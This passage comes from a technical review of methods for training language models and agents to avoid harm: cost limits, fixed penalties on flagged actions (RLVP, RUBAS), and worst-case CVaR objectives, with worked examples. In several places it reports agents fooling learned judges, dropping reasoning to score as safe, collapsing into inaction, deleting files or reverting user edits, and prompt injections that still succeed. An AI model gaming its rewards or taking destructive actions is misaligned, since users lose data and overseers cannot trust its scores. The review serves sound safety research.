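| | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO produced the largest share of safe answers in every comparison without making the models less helpful. The Llama results are better evidence for the rectified cost itself, because Peng and colleagues trained the competing models themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used published ones. RePO did not achieve the stated aim of making every answer safe. Even the cost model used in training classed 4% of the Alpaca-based model's answers as unsafe, and GPT-4 classed 28% as unsafe.

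### A safety test before release

The average cost that training measures is an estimate from a sample, and a model may look safer on the sample than it is. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, designed a method called HC-RLHF to control this error. It sets aside some of the prompts before training. On the others it trains the model much as Safe RLHF does, but with a deliberately pessimistic limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the algorithm calculates an upper bound on its true average cost:

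U = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of held-out answers. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the probability of error that the developer accepts. If U is within the limit, the algorithm releases the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts resemble those in the test.

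With δ = 0.1, a limit of zero, 4,000 held-out answers and a standard deviation of 8, the bound is 0.16 above the measured average. A model with a measured average of −0.3 passes, and one with −0.1 fails.

This protects against misjudging the average but does little about a bad tail. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and the other 1% have a cost of +50. The average is −0.49, the standard deviation is about 5, and with 4,000 held-out answers the bound is about −0.39. The model passes, although one answer in a hundred is severely harmful. If the harm occurred once in 10,000 answers, about two out of three such samples would contain no instance of it, and the sample average would be far from normally distributed.

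Zero cost is also a less reliable safety threshold in HC-RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms that Dai and colleagues used. Rankings depend only on differences in cost, so they do not determine which cost separates safe answers from unsafe ones. The guarantee therefore applies to a learned score that is less closely tied to actual safety than the one in Safe RLHF.

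In 30 runs with a small model and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. In a separate comparison, with one run for each of five limits from 0 to −12, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits and HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

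### Cheaper and broader versions

Safe RLHF requires a reward model, a cost model and a critic for each, as well as the policy and a copy of the initial model. Several later methods are meant to use fewer models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on people's comparisons without a reward model.

Du and colleagues first train one model with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. An answer's reward can be calculated, up to a constant that cancels out in comparisons, from how much more likely this model is than the original to write that answer. They use this calculation in place of a reward model and train a second model on the harmlessness comparisons, with λ in the formula. Their method trains two models where Safe RLHF trains three, and the basic version runs on a single GPU. They also prove bounds on the lost reward and the excess cost, but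 the bounds are tight only if the comparisons cover the kinds of answers that the trained and ideal policies would give. Comparisons that contain no examples of a rare harm do not meet this condition.

Kim, Kim and colleagues go further in *SafeDPO* (2026), showing that, under mild assumptions, the original goal of making every answer safe has an exact solution that a single model can learn directly, with no other networks. Du and colleagues say the method reverses any comparison in which people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, then runs DPO. In Du and colleagues' tests, SafeDPO did clearly worse than their own method.

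A limit can also apply after training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest R − λC. They find λ on a small set of prompts by a simple search, which works because expected cost never rises as λ increases. The approach comes close to DPO-style training, but it depends on being able to throw answers away. An agent cannot produce several complete episodes in a live system and keep the safest, because the others have already happened. (A related training method by some of the same researchers replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, which belongs to the third view.)

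Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the method to models that also take images. Annotators were inconsistent when they labelled answers to images only as safe or unsafe, so the labels for unsafe answers distinguish minor, moderate and severe harm. This is a step towards a cost that reflects severity. Training was also highly unstable, so the researchers bounded the cost budget to steady it. They report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

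### From single answers to agent episodes

Dai and colleagues trained on single answers to single prompts and listed longer conversations as future work. Their setting suited a cost limit better than agents' work does in several ways, one of which is that harm was common. Each processor's batch of 32 answers contained about 17 harmful ones at first, and would still contain nearly one on average at the final rate of 2.45%. A disaster that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would appear in about one of every 300 batches of that size.

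The rarity of disasters also makes the cost model's errors much more serious. In Safe RLHF, the cost model trained on data from all three rounds got the sign right for 86% of answers. If a similar model wrongly marked 14% of harmless episodes as harmful, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms for every real disaster at this rate. The measured average cost would then mostly reflect these false alarms, and the multiplier would respond to them.

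Putting the cost on the last token is less of a problem when the whole episode is one answer and the harm is in its text. An agent may take a hundred actions, with long tool outputs in between, and only one may have done the damage. The harm may also not show in the text, as when a routine delete command is run in the wrong folder. A chatbot can nearly always refuse, which is usually safe, but an agent that stops in the middle of moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished.

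Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) begin to extend the theory in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They treat the interaction as a continuing sequence of steps, allow episodes of different lengths, and use no reward or cost models. Their algorithms provably converge to the best permitted policy, but only when there are finitely many situations and actions and the policy has a separate parameter for each combination. The algorithms also need people to compare whole episodes, and to say whether individual ones were harmful, throughout training.

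## Second view: put a fixed penalty on harmful actions

Constrained training adds a second optimisation, for the multiplier, and usually a second critic to estimate the cost. Supporters of the second view think developers can do without both. They subtract a set amount K from the reward each time a monitor records a harmful action, and otherwise train as before:

R = task reward − K × (number of recorded violations)

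To add a fixed penalty, a developer who already uses GRPO only has to change the program that scores the attempts. The penalty can't oscillate or drift towards zero during a long stretch without harm, as a multiplier adjusted during training can. Constrained training with a constant multiplier amounts to a fixed penalty, so a developer who already knows the right value doesn't need to search for it.

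Supporters also argue that bad actions are easier to detect than progress. A program can immediately detect that an agent ran a delete command outside its working folder or phoned a customer outside business hours. Judging whether the agent is closer to fixing a piece of software can be as hard as fixing it. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call environments with this imbalance "asymmetric verifiers" and argue that developers should use their automatic checks to catch bad actions. Li has a commercial interest in the method because he works at Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls and handle customer service for users.

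### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a risky way of working earns g more task reward per episode than a safe one, and causes harm in a share p of episodes. The penalty lowers its average reward by p × K, so the safe way scores higher if:

K > g / p

If an agent breaks a rule by choice, the violation happens every time it works that way, so p = 1 and the penalty only has to exceed the gain. If skipping an approval step earns an agent 0.10 more per episode, a penalty of 0.11 is enough. The hurried agent also gains 0.10, but it wipes the database by accident, with p = 0.0001, so the penalty has to exceed 0.10 / 0.0001 = 1,000, the same value as the multiplier.

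If the monitor catches only half of the disasters, the penalty has to exceed 2,000. False alarms are a bigger problem, because each one subtracts 1,000 from the careful agent's reward. Eight false alarms per 10,000 episodes would reduce its reward by 0.80 per episode on average, which is its entire average reward. An agent that did nothing would then score just as well, provided the monitor never flagged it.

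Developers can avoid much of this by penalising the choice that leads to the accident. The hurried agent rarely wipes a database, but it skips its checks in every episode. If a program can detect that the agent ran an irreversible command without checking it first, a total penalty of 0.11 per episode is enough, and eight false alarms per 10,000 episodes would lower the careful agent's average reward by less than 0.0001. This only works if the developer knows in advance which precaution prevents which harm, and if the precaution leaves a trace that a program can check.

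### Noise from a rare, large penalty

A penalty of the right average size can still be very hard to learn from. A penalty K that occurs with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)K². With K = 1,000 and p = 0.0001, the variance is about 100 per episode, compared with 0.09 for the hurried agent's task reward (1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 otherwise). The policy gradient is an average over sampled returns, so it becomes noisier too. Estimating the hurried agent's average reward with a standard error of 0.05, half the gap between the two agents, takes 36 episodes without the penalty and about 40,000 with it, of which about four would contain a disaster.

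Lowering the penalty K doesn't make its average effect easier to estimate, because the average and the standard deviation both shrink in proportion. Over N episodes, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where p is the chance of a disaster in each episode. Getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 disasters, or a million episodes if p is 1 in 10,000.

The noise is easy to see in a single group. Suppose eight attempts all skip their checks, seven of them earn 1, and the eighth wipes a database and scores −1,000. Under Dr. GRPO, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of about −876 and the other seven get about +125 each, although they took the same risk. Over many groups, training still discourages skipping checks, but one such update can move the weights a long way in a more or less arbitrary direction.

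Standard GRPO avoids these extremes, but because it divides by the standard deviation, a disaster gets an advantage of −2.65 whatever the size of K. A disaster happens only once in 10,000 hurried attempts, so it adds about −0.0003 to their average advantage, while they usually receive +0.14 for finishing more tasks. No value of K can make up the difference, so the condition K > g/p doesn't help a developer who adds the penalty to the reward and trains with standard GRPO.

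### RLVP: a penalty on the offending action

Li and Shi keep the penalty out of the total score. In RLVP, a rule engine, which is an ordinary program with no learned parts, examines every action along with the situation just before it. If an action breaks a rule, such as by deleting data or placing a call before a required check, the engine attaches a penalty to that action's tokens. If an action meets an outstanding obligation, such as by carrying out the check, the engine gives its tokens a credit. The outcome reward still applies to the attempt as a whole.

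Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a penalty in the total score would discourage the harmless actions along with the harmful one. In an experiment with chains of file operations, Li and Shi found that moving the rule-based rewards from the tokens into the total score doubled the number of episodes the agent needed to reach their success threshold.

They also normalise the two signals separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward does not drown out a sparse penalty. To explain why the second signal helps, they write the reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ the rule-based score and β its weight. Within a group of attempts at one task:

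Var(R) = Var(O) + β² × Var(Φ) + 2β × Cov(O, Φ)

If all the attempts fail or all succeed, O is the same for each, and only the middle term remains. The penalty then provides the whole update for a group from which standard GRPO would learn nothing. Li and Shi argue that a penalty can almost always do this early in training, because some attempts break a rule and others don't. That holds for common violations but not for rare ones. If one attempt in 10,000 causes a disaster, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight will include one, and a penalty for disasters adds no variance to the other groups.

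Their four design rules are:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The cheapest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the agent's reason to act, and use the penalty only to steer how it acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. Without the credit, agents learned more slowly and less reliably.
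4. Make sure that the agent sometimes produces the compliant behaviour and cannot fake it. RLVP starts training with a few scripted examples of compliance, and relies on fixed rules because an agent can learn to fool a learned judge.

Once the agent complies nearly all the time, Li and Shi phase out the penalty and the credit until the training reward no longer depends on the rules.

They used a protected file to test whether the agent needed scripted examples. The agent had to read an access-control file and request access before editing the protected file, or its changes would silently fail. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its prompt included the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After one demonstration, the agent solved every held-out task.

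The evidence against learned judges comes from a customer-service task in which a copy of the model judged the model's attempts. The judge caught every violation and 94% of its flags were correct, yet the agents trained on its judgements still committed 0.94 violations per episode and ended with a success rate of zero. Li and Shi attribute this to the judge's false alarms. Agents that received the same penalties from the rule engine ended with 0.38 violations per episode and a success rate of 0.33. The standard deviation of that success rate was 0.47, as it would be if one of three runs succeeded completely and the other two failed completely, so the rule engine may have worked only once.

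### Results on TerminalBench

Li and Shi first tested the full method on their own system-administration and customer-service tasks, which had rules such as reading a file before changing it. Agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With RLVP, nearly all episodes were free of violations and task success stayed high, for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

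TerminalBench is a more realistic test because the agent runs real shell commands in an isolated container, and the environment can flag destructive ones, such as dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, five times with each method. The table gives the means and standard deviations.

| | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
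| Task success | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

RLVP cut violations almost sixfold, and the agent did not achieve this by doing less. Task success was too low under both methods to show how much the penalty would hurt a competent agent's performance. Li and Shi acknowledge this and leave a test on a stronger model to future work. The agents trained with RLVP still committed about two violations in every three episodes. The untreated agent committed nearly four per episode, which gave training many violations to penalize, so the result is weak evidence about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

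Live phone calls motivated the work, but no experiment involved them. Li and Shi disclose that a coding agent did the planning, coding, experiments and writing under their direction. One early theorem-proving result reversed when they reran the same configuration, and after that they reported only results from repeated runs. Independent replication would therefore be especially useful.

### When the penalty leads to inaction

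If a reward consists only of penalties, an agent gets the highest possible reward, zero, by doing nothing. Li and Shi showed the effect of such a reward by training a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. When they penalized every step that produced an error and gave no reward for completing the proof, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. The model kept learning in every run with three other reward signals, none of which included a penalty.

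When Li and Shi added a credit for progress to the same penalty, the model reached full success in one run but still collapsed in the other two. An outcome reward does not reliably prevent collapse either, because it can counteract the penalty only if the agent sometimes succeeds. When every attempt in a group fails, only the penalty makes their scores differ, so the attempts that did the least score best. Hard tasks therefore carry the greatest risk of inaction, especially early in training.

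The choice of rules also matters. τ-bench is a benchmark in which agents must apply a company's policies. On its airline customer-service tasks, general rules, such as confirming before a risky call, made the agent stop making risky calls within a few updates. Rules taken from the airline's policies, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect, but they still did not beat training on the outcome alone. Li and Shi explain that the rules define which changes are allowed, whereas the hard part is working out which allowed change the customer wants.

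Someone also has to write the rules. Li and Shi wrote theirs by hand and also tried three general rules that depend only on the tool's category (whether it observes, changes, verifies or finishes something) and the environment's error codes. In the file-operation tasks, the general rules worked almost as well as the hand-written ones. But a tool's category doesn't indicate whether a folder holds test data or the only copy of a customer's data.

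### RUBAS: penalties within a rubric

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, score safety and usefulness together using a checklist for each task. The checklist covers four dimensions:

- tool-use safety, or whether the agent avoided forbidden tools and unsafe sequences of calls;
- argument safety, or whether the inputs it gave to the tools were permitted;
- response safety, or whether its final answer was safe;
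- helpfulness, or whether it completed a legitimate request.

A language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the tasks and their checklists. Programs check every item except whether the agent refused, which a separate model judges. Each dimension gets a score from −1 to 1, and the reward is a weighted average of the four. An agent that runs out of tokens before finishing gets −0.5. Loye and colleagues also deduct 0.6 when the final response comes with no reasoning, because models could otherwise leave it out to get a safe score.

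For harmful requests, tool-use safety has a weight of 3.0, argument safety 0.5 and response safety 2.5. Helpfulness has no weight, so refusing doesn't lower the reward. For harmless requests, helpfulness has a weight of 3.0 and each safety dimension 0.5. If all four dimensions apply to a harmless request, dropping from full marks to zero on tool-use safety lowers the reward by 0.22, while the same drop on helpfulness lowers it by 1.33. By the formula K > g/p, a penalty of 0.22 deters a shortcut worth 0.10 only if the shortcut leads to harm in more than 45% of episodes. The hurried agent's disasters happen in ordinary tasks like these, where the safety weights are lowest.

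The training set contained 2,000 harmful tasks, 235 sensitive ones (legitimate requests in risky areas) and 118 harmless ones. Loye and colleagues trained three models on them with GRPO, using eight attempts per task and at most four turns per attempt. They compared RUBAS with a simpler reward that the agent received only if it passed every check. For a harmful request, that meant refusing without using any tool. "Average risk" in the table is the mean of four safety benchmarks, which measure unsafe behaviour, compliance with harmful requests and susceptibility to malicious instructions. "Utility" is accuracy on a function-calling benchmark.

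| Model | Training | Average risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| | Simple rule | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| | RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| | Simple rule | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| | RUBAS | 24.8% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| | Simple rule | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| | RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0% |

RUBAS substantially reduced risk on both Qwen models but lowered utility by three or four points. On the 14-billion-parameter model, it was barely safer than the simple rule, and 78.0% of one benchmark's prompt injections still succeeded. In all three training runs with the simple rule, GLM-4.7-Flash became useless, producing repetitive text or no longer calling tools. RUBAS avoided this collapse. The collapse also lowered the model's risk score, so safety results should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

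Loye and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time on Qwen3-8B. Removing response safety lowered the safety score (100% minus average risk) by 12.0 points. Removing argument safety raised the score by 6.2 points but lowered utility by 3.8, which suggests that some of the measured safety comes from an agent doing less.

One of their case studies raises the same doubt. A user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps. Agents trained with the simple rule, and with two other methods, deleted a camera app and a banking app. The agent trained with RUBAS asked which apps to remove, which Loye and colleagues present as recognition of the risk. But its recorded reasoning doesn't mention risk. It mentions only the lack of a tool for checking app sizes, although the search tool used by the other agents listed them. The agent may therefore have avoided the harm without recognizing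 the risk.

Harmful tasks also made up 85% of the training set. Episodes were short, and every task was synthetic. Loye and colleagues recommend combining the method with runtime monitoring and human confirmation of high-impact actions.

### What laboratories report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's capabilities and safety, describes a training signal of this type. OpenAI had found that its coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. So during reinforcement learning, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI also added prompting to its command-line tool so that the agent clarifies such conflicts with the user, and built a new evaluation of destructive actions to measure the effect. The card for an earlier model,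 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, already had a section on avoiding data-destructive actions.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card describes a bonus for leaving a simulated user's edits alone. If every episode contains such edits, a bonus of b for keeping them ranks attempts exactly as a penalty of b for reverting them would, because the two rewards differ only by a constant. The simulated user also ensured that training included situations where the agent could revert a user's edits.

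The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more general, listing alignment improvements that range from the composition of the pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and workplace tests the model was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour.

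When an agent reverts a user's edits, it does so on purpose, so a modest signal can discourage it, but some destructive actions are accidents. In July 2026, the news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases, which OpenAI described as extremely rare. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this mostly happened when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox. The agent tried to make a temporary directory by changing the variable that stores the home folder's location, and then deleted the home folder by mistake.

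Because deletions were so rare, a penalty for the deletion alone would have to be very large, and training might never contain one. A penalty for changing that variable would apply every time the agent took the shortcut, so it could be small. But a developer would have had to foresee the danger to write that rule before July.

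## Third view: train on the worst outcomes

Cost limits and fixed penalties both rely on averages over all episodes. Supporters of the third view want training to raise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over only the worst episodes.

### The case for looking at the tail

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. A hospital could reasonably refuse a treatment plan that improves the average patient's outcome but sometimes makes a minority sicker.

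In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object that limiting average cost allows safety compensation, where very safe outputs offset unsafe ones, and requires a second preference model. An objective based on the worst outcomes can use a single preference model.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) point out in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that older mean-variance objectives, which penalise the variance of returns, underestimate rare catastrophes. CVaR comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 how to optimise it.

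### Value at risk and CVaR

The value at risk (VaR) is the return that separates the worst share α of episodes from the rest. Formally, it is the smallest number ν for which at least a share α of episodes have a return of ν or less. If exactly 5% of episodes earn 0.2 or less, the VaR at a risk level of 5% is 0.2, whether those episodes earn 0.1 or −1,000. CVaR does depend on how bad they are, because it is their average:

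CVaR = E[ R | R ≤ ν ]

This formula works when returns vary smoothly. If many episodes have exactly the return ν, it includes all of them, which may be far more than a share α. Rockafellar and Uryasev's form avoids the problem:

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[ max(η − R, 0) ] }

Here η is a trial threshold, and max(η − R, 0) is the shortfall, or how far an episode's return R falls below η. Raising η increases the first term but also the average shortfall, which is multiplied by 1/α. The best η is the VaR.

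The careful and hurried agents show the effect. Suppose for now that grading gives partial credit, so that the hurried agent earns 0.90 in every ordinary episode and the careful agent 0.80. One hurried episode in 10,000 ends in a disaster, which subtracts 100. At a risk level of 5%, the best threshold for the hurried agent is 0.90, and its CVaR is:

0.90 − (1/0.05) × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.70

Counting the episodes directly gives the same result. Of 100,000 hurried episodes, the worst 5,000 consist of ten disasters at −99.1 and 4,990 ordinary episodes at 0.90. Their average is 0.70. The careful agent never causes a disaster, so its CVaR is 0.80 at every risk level.

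| Risk level | Hurried agent | Careful agent | Weight of one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| 1% | −0.10 | 0.80 | 10,000 |

The agents tie at α = 10% because CVaR multiplies the penalty for a rare disaster by 1/α, which raises it from 100 to 1,000. A multiplier or fixed penalty of 1,000 also makes them equal, so in this example choosing a risk level amounts to choosing the size of a penalty. The amplification stops growing once α falls to the disaster rate, where CVaR is the average return of the disasters, −99.1.

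The best argument for CVaR may be that optimising it is equivalent to solving a robust optimisation problem, as Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. CVaR is the lowest average return that an opponent could cause by changing how often each kind of episode occurs, without making any kind more than 1/α times as frequent. At α = 5%, the opponent would make disasters 20 times as common, or one in 500 episodes, and the hurried agent would earn 0.90 − 100/500 = 0.70. An owner who suspects that deployment will be much more dangerous than training has a reason to want this protection.

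CVaR can also replace the average in a cost limit. The worst costs are the highest, so here CVaR averages the top share α. A CVaR limit guards against safety compensation. In the earlier example, where one of 10,000 episodes was a disaster with a cost of 9,000, the average met a limit of zero, but the CVaR at 5% is 17, which exceeds it. The algorithms in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) keep expected performance as the objective and put CVaR in the constraint. Tamar and colleagues describe the same use as a straightforward extension of their method.

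### The CVaR policy gradient

Training a policy to raise CVaR requires the gradient of CVaR with respect to the weights. Tamar and colleagues derived this gradient for policies that affect which outcomes occur, a case earlier CVaR methods did not cover. Let f(z), which depends on the weights, be the probability density of the return z.

1. CVaR is the average return in the tail, or (1/α) × ∫ z f(z) dz, where the integral runs from the lowest possible return up to ν.
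2. Changing the weights alters both the density and the boundary, so ∇CVaR = (1/α) × [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + ν f(ν) ∇ν ].
3. The tail always contains a share α of the episodes, so the two effects on its total probability must cancel: ∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(ν) ∇ν = 0.
4. Substituting step 3 into step 2 removes ∇ν and leaves ∇CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ (z − ν) ∇f(z) dz.
5. Since ∇f = f × ∇ log f, the integral is an average over the tail.

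For whole episodes, the terms for the environment's behaviour drop out as they do in the ordinary policy gradient, which gives:

∇CVaR = E[ (R(τ) − ν) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | R(τ) ≤ ν ]

The algorithm estimates this from a batch of N episodes by sorting them by return, taking the return at position αN from the bottom as ν, and averaging over the episodes up to that position. R − ν is never positive for these episodes, so the update only pushes the policy away from bad episodes, and it pushes harder the worse they are.

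Here the baseline subtracted from the return must be the VaR, whereas the ordinary policy gradient allows any constant. Tamar and colleagues show that without this baseline, a policy gradient applied to the worst episodes does not approach the true gradient even with unlimited data, and its error can be arbitrarily large. With N sampled episodes, the bias of their own estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. They prove that training converges, but only to a local optimum. They also assume that returns vary continuously, which is not true of a pass-or-fail reward.

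Following the CVaR gradient can lead to a local optimum that is worse than the best policy. In the example with partial credit, a purely hurried policy has a CVaR of 0.70 at a risk level of 5%. If it became careful in 3% of its episodes, those episodes would earn 0.80 instead of 0.90 and join the disasters in the worst 5%, lowering CVaR to about 0.65. At 5% careful episodes, CVaR would be 0.61. It rises only beyond that point, reaching 0.80 for a policy that is always careful. An algorithm that follows the exact gradient from a mostly hurried policy would therefore remove what little caution the policy had.

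### Wasted episodes and unnoticed successes

Greenberg and colleagues identify two weaknesses of this gradient. The first is that it wastes most episodes. Risk levels are often between 1% and 5%, so training runs 20 to 100 episodes for each one it learns from. This is slow and expensive for an agent whose episodes take many minutes and use paid services. The gradient also fits badly with GRPO, since the worst 5% of a group of eight attempts is less than half an attempt. The algorithm would have to pick the worst episodes from a whole batch, where a low return may only mean that the task was hard.

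The second weakness is what Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". They show it in a maze with a short path and a long path to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses a point for each step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes 32 points on average. The short path gives the best average return and the long path the best CVaR at 5%. Under standard CVaR training, the agent never learned to take the long path, because the worst 5% of episodes were those in which it met the guard or never reached the target. The updates therefore never included its successful trips along the long path.

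Learning can stop altogether when many episodes share the same lowest return. Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. In their maze, training reached a policy with which about 90% of episodes met neither the guard nor the target and earned the same low return. If the worst episodes all have the return ν, then R − ν is zero for each of them and so is the update. With a barrier covering a share β of episodes, where β is greater than α, they prove that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most:

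n × exp( −2N(β − α)² )

All-or-nothing rewards create this situation. The careful agent fails a fifth of its tasks, so if it earns 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, β is 0.20. With a risk level of 5% and 400 episodes per batch, the chance that the agent learns anything from any of 1,000 updates is below two in 100,000.

The proposed remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first starts training at a risk level of 100%, which is the plain average, and gradually lowers it so that the policy learns from successes first. The second is a separate sampler that learns which conditions produce bad returns and chooses them more often. Sampling straight from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of α or more, which makes up for the discarded episodes. In the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, CeSoR learned faster than standard CVaR training and reached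 a higher average and a higher CVaR.

The sampler requires control over the training conditions, which the next section considers for agents. The gradual schedule could backfire in the example of the two administrators. The hurried agent does better on average, so the first phase would teach the policy to hurry, and the policy would stay at the local optimum after the risk level was lowered.

### A critic for CVaR

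A critic normally learns from the Bellman recursion, in which the value of a situation is the average of the next reward plus the value of the next situation. This works because an average over whole episodes can be computed from averages over steps, but CVaR can't be computed this way. Whether losing one point would put an episode among the worst 5% depends on how many points the agent has already earned, which the current situation may not show.

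Muni and colleagues build on a solution that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott found in 2011. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula splits the task into two steps. The first step fixes a threshold η and finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall, which is an ordinary average. To do this, the algorithm adds one number to the state, the amount b still needed to reach the threshold, which starts at η and falls by each reward the agent earns. An outer search then picks the best threshold. *Saute RL* similarly gives the policy its remaining cost allowance.

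Bäuerle and Ott's version has a practical flaw, because the shortfall is known only at the end of the episode. The agent gets no signal along the way even if the task gives rewards at every step. Muni and colleagues also show that, among bounded value functions, the recursion has a single useless solution, which predicts zero everywhere. Their repair is to pay out the reduction in the shortfall at each step. Leaving out discounting, the new reward is:

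max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

These rewards add up to the shortfall at the start minus the shortfall at the end, so the best policy stays the same. The new recursion converges from any bounded starting point, and one run gives policies for all risk levels. But Muni and colleagues' algorithms store values on a grid of possible b, which suits small problems.

The repair changes little for an agent that is rewarded once, after its last action, because the new reward is zero at any step where r is zero. The repair would help where a monitor attaches penalties to individual actions, since a penalty that increases the shortfall would then count immediately.

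### Tests on language models

In Risk-Averse RLHF, Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the idea of a gradual schedule. Their method first fine-tunes a model on examples of good text, then trains it with PPO and a single reward model. At first each update uses the whole batch. The share of highest-scoring answers that the method drops then grows at a steady rate until only the worst share α remains. The method uses PPO's critic as the baseline instead of the VaR, so Tamar and colleagues' proof does not cover it.

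The tests used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models wrote completions of at most 48 tokens, aiming to finish film reviews with positive sentiment or continue toxic online comments without toxicity. On the film-review prompts with the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after Risk-Averse RLHF. The two scores after training had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 across three runs, so the gain is likely but not certain. Risk-Averse RLHF also did best on both toxicity datasets. The text became slightly less fluent, as measured by how well the model predicts a fixed set of good reviews.

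These figures cover the worst prompts, not the worst answers, so a dangerous answer to an ordinary prompt would not show up in them. The study of settings used risk levels between 20% and 40%, thousands of times the frequency of the hurried agent's disasters.

A deployer might want more caution from a medical assistant than from a tool for writing fiction. Risk-Averse RLHF needs a separate model for each risk level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that receives the risk level as an input. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's form directly as the training objective. A small network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and risk level. Training raises the threshold when fewer than a share α of answers score below it, and lowers it when more do. The risk level also adjusts some of the language model's attention weights,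 which adds about 1% to the number of parameters.

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at levels in between. On prompts that invite harmful answers, the score was the negative of a cost model's output, averaged over the worst answers. The table compares the new model with Risk-Averse RLHF models, each trained at a single level.

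| Model | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse, trained at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse, trained at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse, trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 |

A single model nearly matched separately trained ones. The model trained at 10% did better than the one trained at 90%, even on the worst 80% of answers. Caution therefore did not lower this score, but the score measured only harmlessness, so an unhelpful refusal could do well on it. On film reviews there was a trade-off. The model trained at 10% scored 0.79 on the worst 80% of answers and the one trained at 90% scored 0.89, although the standard deviations were about 0.25.

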